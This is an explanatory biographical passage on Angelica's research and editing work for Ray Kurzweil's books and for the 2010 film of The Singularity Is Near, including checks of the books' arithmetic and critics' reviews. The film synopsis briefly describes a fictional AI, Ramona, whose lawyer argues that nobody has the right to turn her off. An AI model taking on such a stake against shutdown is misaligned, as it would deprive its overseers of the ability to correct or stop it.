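In its biography of Angelica, the Lifeboat Foundation calls her "editor and chief researcher" of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and of *Fantastic Voyage*, a book about living longer that he wrote with the physician Terry Grossman. The National Space Society, in its own biography, says only that she edited Kurzweil's "two recent books", without naming them. These are probably the same two, but the society's biography could be late enough to include *Transcend*, which Kurzweil and Grossman published in 2009.

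A researcher finds facts and figures, traces them to a reliable source and checks that the author has used them correctly, while an editor works on the text to make the argument clear. The best evidence that Angelica did both jobs is Kurzweil's own thanks to her.

### *The Singularity Is Near*

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) argued that information technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps people build the next, a pattern he called the law of accelerating returns. He expected scientists to learn from detailed scans how the brain works, and a computer to then pass for human in conversation by 2029. He predicted that people would merge with far more powerful machines around 2045, his date for the Singularity, and that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would by then be overcoming disease and ageing. Scientific American called the book a "manifesto"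 for "a kind of earthly nirvana".

In the book's *Acknowledgments* (2005), Kurzweil writes that Angelica's "devoted and insightful efforts led our research team" and that she used her "outstanding editing skills" to help him articulate the book's complex issues. "Chief researcher" is a fair description, because she is the only person he credits with leading the research. The adjectives do not mean much, since he is generous to nearly everyone he thanks.

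Angelica was one of several editors who worked on the book. Rick Kot was Kurzweil's editor at Viking, the publisher, and Timothy Mennel was the copy editor. Angelica worked for Kurzweil, so she probably improved his drafts before Viking received them. Sarah Black, now the Kurzweil Library's editor, also did both research and editing.

The research team had 16 members, including Angelica. Kurzweil singles out Kathryn Myronuk for "a major contribution to the research and the notes". He also lists seven of the 16 as members of the KurzweilAI.net team, which he thanks separately for research support. The science news that Angelica read for the newsletter was probably useful for both the website and the book.

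She was also one of ten in-house readers. Another 16 people reviewed the scientific content, each in a particular field. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle reviewed the material on nanotechnology. Both advocated molecular manufacturing, so they were well placed to catch technical mistakes but unlikely to object, as Smalley had, that it was impossible. Damien Broderick, who read the material on the Singularity, later edited *Year Million*, and this may be how Angelica came to write her essay for it.

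### *Fantastic Voyage*

*Fantastic Voyage* came out first, on October 27, 2004, according to *Other Books by Ray Kurzweil*, a page on the website for *The Singularity Is Near*. Its argument is that readers do not need a cure for ageing yet. They only need to stay alive until one arrives. Kurzweil and Grossman, in *From Fantastic Voyage*, an excerpt, divide the journey into three "bridges":

1. Use what doctors already know to stay healthy and slow ageing.
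2. Live long enough to benefit from biotechnology, such as drugs designed at the molecular level and replacement tissues grown from a patient's own cells.
3. Live long enough after that for nanotechnology and artificial intelligence to keep the body going indefinitely.

They borrow a comparison from the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who points out that a house can last indefinitely if its owner keeps repairing it. But people do not yet understand bodies as completely as they understand houses.

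The first bridge is useful even if the others never appear, since advice on preventing heart disease does not depend on nanotechnology. The larger promise depends on timing. Kurzweil and Grossman wrote that many experts expected that within a decade, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. That did not happen. In the United States, life expectancy was barely rising by 2014 and fell in 2015.

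The Lifeboat biography is the only source for Angelica's title on this book, but the title is plausible. The two books came out 11 months apart and overlapped in subject, and Kurzweil says he and Grossman exchanged 10,000 e-mails about health and biotechnology. It would have made sense to use the same researchers for both. Angelica had also worked on biomedical inventions at Technology Innovations, which would have helped her with the medical material.

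### The research a chapter needed

The second chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, which presents the evidence for the law of accelerating returns, gives a good idea of the work involved. The book's *Contents* (2005) lists topics ranging from evolution and the life cycle of inventions ("From Goat Skins to Downloads") to DNA sequencing, computer memory and the internet. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists some of the many graphs, including those of processor speeds, hard-drive storage per dollar, the size of the genetic database GenBank and the number of scientific citations on nanotechnology.

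Whoever makes graphs like these has to find figures that go back years or decades, often from sources that did not measure quite the same thing, adjust prices for inflation, and decide which machines to include. For example, the graph of computing power per dollar in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) starts in 1939 and uses the best value achieved, in constant 2023 dollars. It leaves out earlier electromechanical devices because they are hard to compare with programmable computers.

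The graphs use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so steady exponential growth looks like a straight line. The slope gives the time the quantity takes to double. A small error in that time hardly changes how the line looks, but it has a large effect on a forecast.

In *Fantastic Voyage*, Kurzweil and Grossman wrote that the capability of particular information technologies, including what a given sum would buy, was doubling each year. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. His graph ends in 2023, so computing power per dollar doubled about every 16 months over those 18 years, the rate he also gives elsewhere in that book. Doubling every year would have multiplied it by about 262,000, more than 20 times the increase he reported.

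Another sum in *Fantastic Voyage* shows why an editor should check the arithmetic. Kurzweil and Grossman say that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the 21st century will therefore bring 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. If the rate doubles smoothly from its level in 2000, the total is:

(10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

Their figure is about what one gets by applying each decade's final rate to every year in it, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460. The difference matters little to their argument, since this century's progress is about a thousand times the last one's by either method. A harder problem is that nobody has a unit for "a year of progress", so no researcher could confirm either number.

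The LessWrong review makes a more serious complaint, that Kurzweil seems to have cherry-picked his examples, omitting the many technologies that break his law. Airliners, for instance, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Fact-checking would not solve this problem, because a selection of accurate graphs can still mislead. The claim is easier to defend if limited to information technology, as it is in Kurzweil's 2024 book.

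No source links Angelica to any particular graph, note or passage, so the chapter's strengths and mistakes cannot be attributed to her. In the *Acknowledgments*, Kurzweil takes sole responsibility for any remaining errors.

### The later books

In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil argued that the neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for perception, memory and critical thinking, uses one basic method throughout, recognising patterns and combining them into more complex ones. If he is right, engineers could build the same method into machines without copying every detail of the brain.

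Kurzweil thanks Angelica in that book for "devoted and exceptional research support" and lists her again with the KurzweilAI.net team. He does not mention any editing by her or say who led the research. He also thanks Black for research insights and Cindy Mason for research support and ideas on artificial intelligence. Angelica may have had a smaller role than in 2005, but the acknowledgments are weak evidence of this because most are only a line long.

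Kurzweil discusses Watson in the book's introduction. Angelica was familiar with the subject, having interviewed IBM's Eric Brown about it the year before. Some people had argued that Watson did not understand anything because it only did statistics. Kurzweil replied that the neocortex works in a mathematically similar way, so by that standard humans do not understand anything either. This answers the objection only if his theory of the neocortex is correct. Angelica's interview may have been useful background for the passage, but he does not say so.

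Angelica clearly had a smaller part in *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Kurzweil thanks her only as one of 16 people in "the Kurzweil team", for their "significant research, writing, and logistical support". This group credit does not show that she wrote any of the book. He credits John-Clark Levin with the research and data analysis that served as "a basic foundation of this book", and thanks Black and Nanda Barker-Hook individually for research and writing help. Angelica had probably left Kurzweil's company at least three years before the book came out. She may have worked on it at an early stage, or Kurzweil may have been acknowledging her earlier help.

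### The film

The Lifeboat biography also names Angelica as "director of research for the coming film" of *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil wrote the screenplay for the 2010 film and directed it with Anthony Waller, while Toshi Hoo directed the interviews. The film is separate from *Transcendent Man*, Barry Ptolemy's 2009 documentary about Kurzweil.

*The Singularity Is Near Movie Trailer* (2014), a notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes the film as a documentary intertwined with "a B-line narrative story". The story's main character is Ramona, the website's former host, played by Pauley Perrette. According to Moria Reviews' *The Singularity is Near*, the story takes up about half the film and is set in 2045.

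Ramona is an artificial intelligence who explores virtual worlds, where humans reject her. She detects what she thinks is a nanobot attack and tries to stop it, and Homeland Security arrests her. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz, playing himself, argues in court that she is sentient and that nobody has the right to turn her off. To prove she is sentient, she must pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince human judges that it is a person. The motivational speaker Tony Robbins coaches her for the test.

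The story closely follows the interviews. When the experts discuss nanobot attacks, for example, Ramona encounters one. The interviewees include three well-known critics of Kurzweil's ideas:

- **Bill Joy** wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work on self-copying technologies.
- **Bill McKibben**, an environmental writer, had argued in his book *Enough* (2003) that people should not redesign themselves through genetic engineering and similar technologies.
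- **Mitch Kapor**, the founder of the software company Lotus, had bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029.

Joy and McKibben took the technologies seriously and wanted limits on them. Kapor doubted that machines would become that capable so soon. Another interviewee, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected artificial intelligence to surpass people but had long warned that it could be disastrous if its designers got its goals wrong.

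The film included some opposing views but still favoured Kurzweil. Of the 19 interviewees listed by Moria Reviews, seven had helped with the book as reviewers or contributors to its dialogues. The plot also favours his position, since Ramona tries to defeat the nanobots, which is much closer to Kurzweil's faith in better defences than to Joy's proposal to stop the research.

Moria Reviews liked the film's big ideas but found it close to "a self-congratulatory puff-piece", since Kurzweil wrote, produced and co-directed it and appeared as interviewer and interviewee. Moria Reviews also asked why companies would share life-extending treatments with people who could not pay, and whether brain implants would let governments or advertisers monitor thoughts. These are good questions, because a technology can arrive when Kurzweil predicts and still benefit only a few people.

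As director of research, Angelica would have been responsible for the film's facts. This work usually includes finding background material, helping to prepare the interviews and checking what people say in them. She was an obvious choice for the role because she had led the research for the book.

It is less clear whether she kept the title until the film was finished. Neither Moria Reviews nor IEET lists her in the film's credits, but both lists are short and include no researchers. The Lifeboat biography is at least two years older than the film, so her job could have changed in the meantime.
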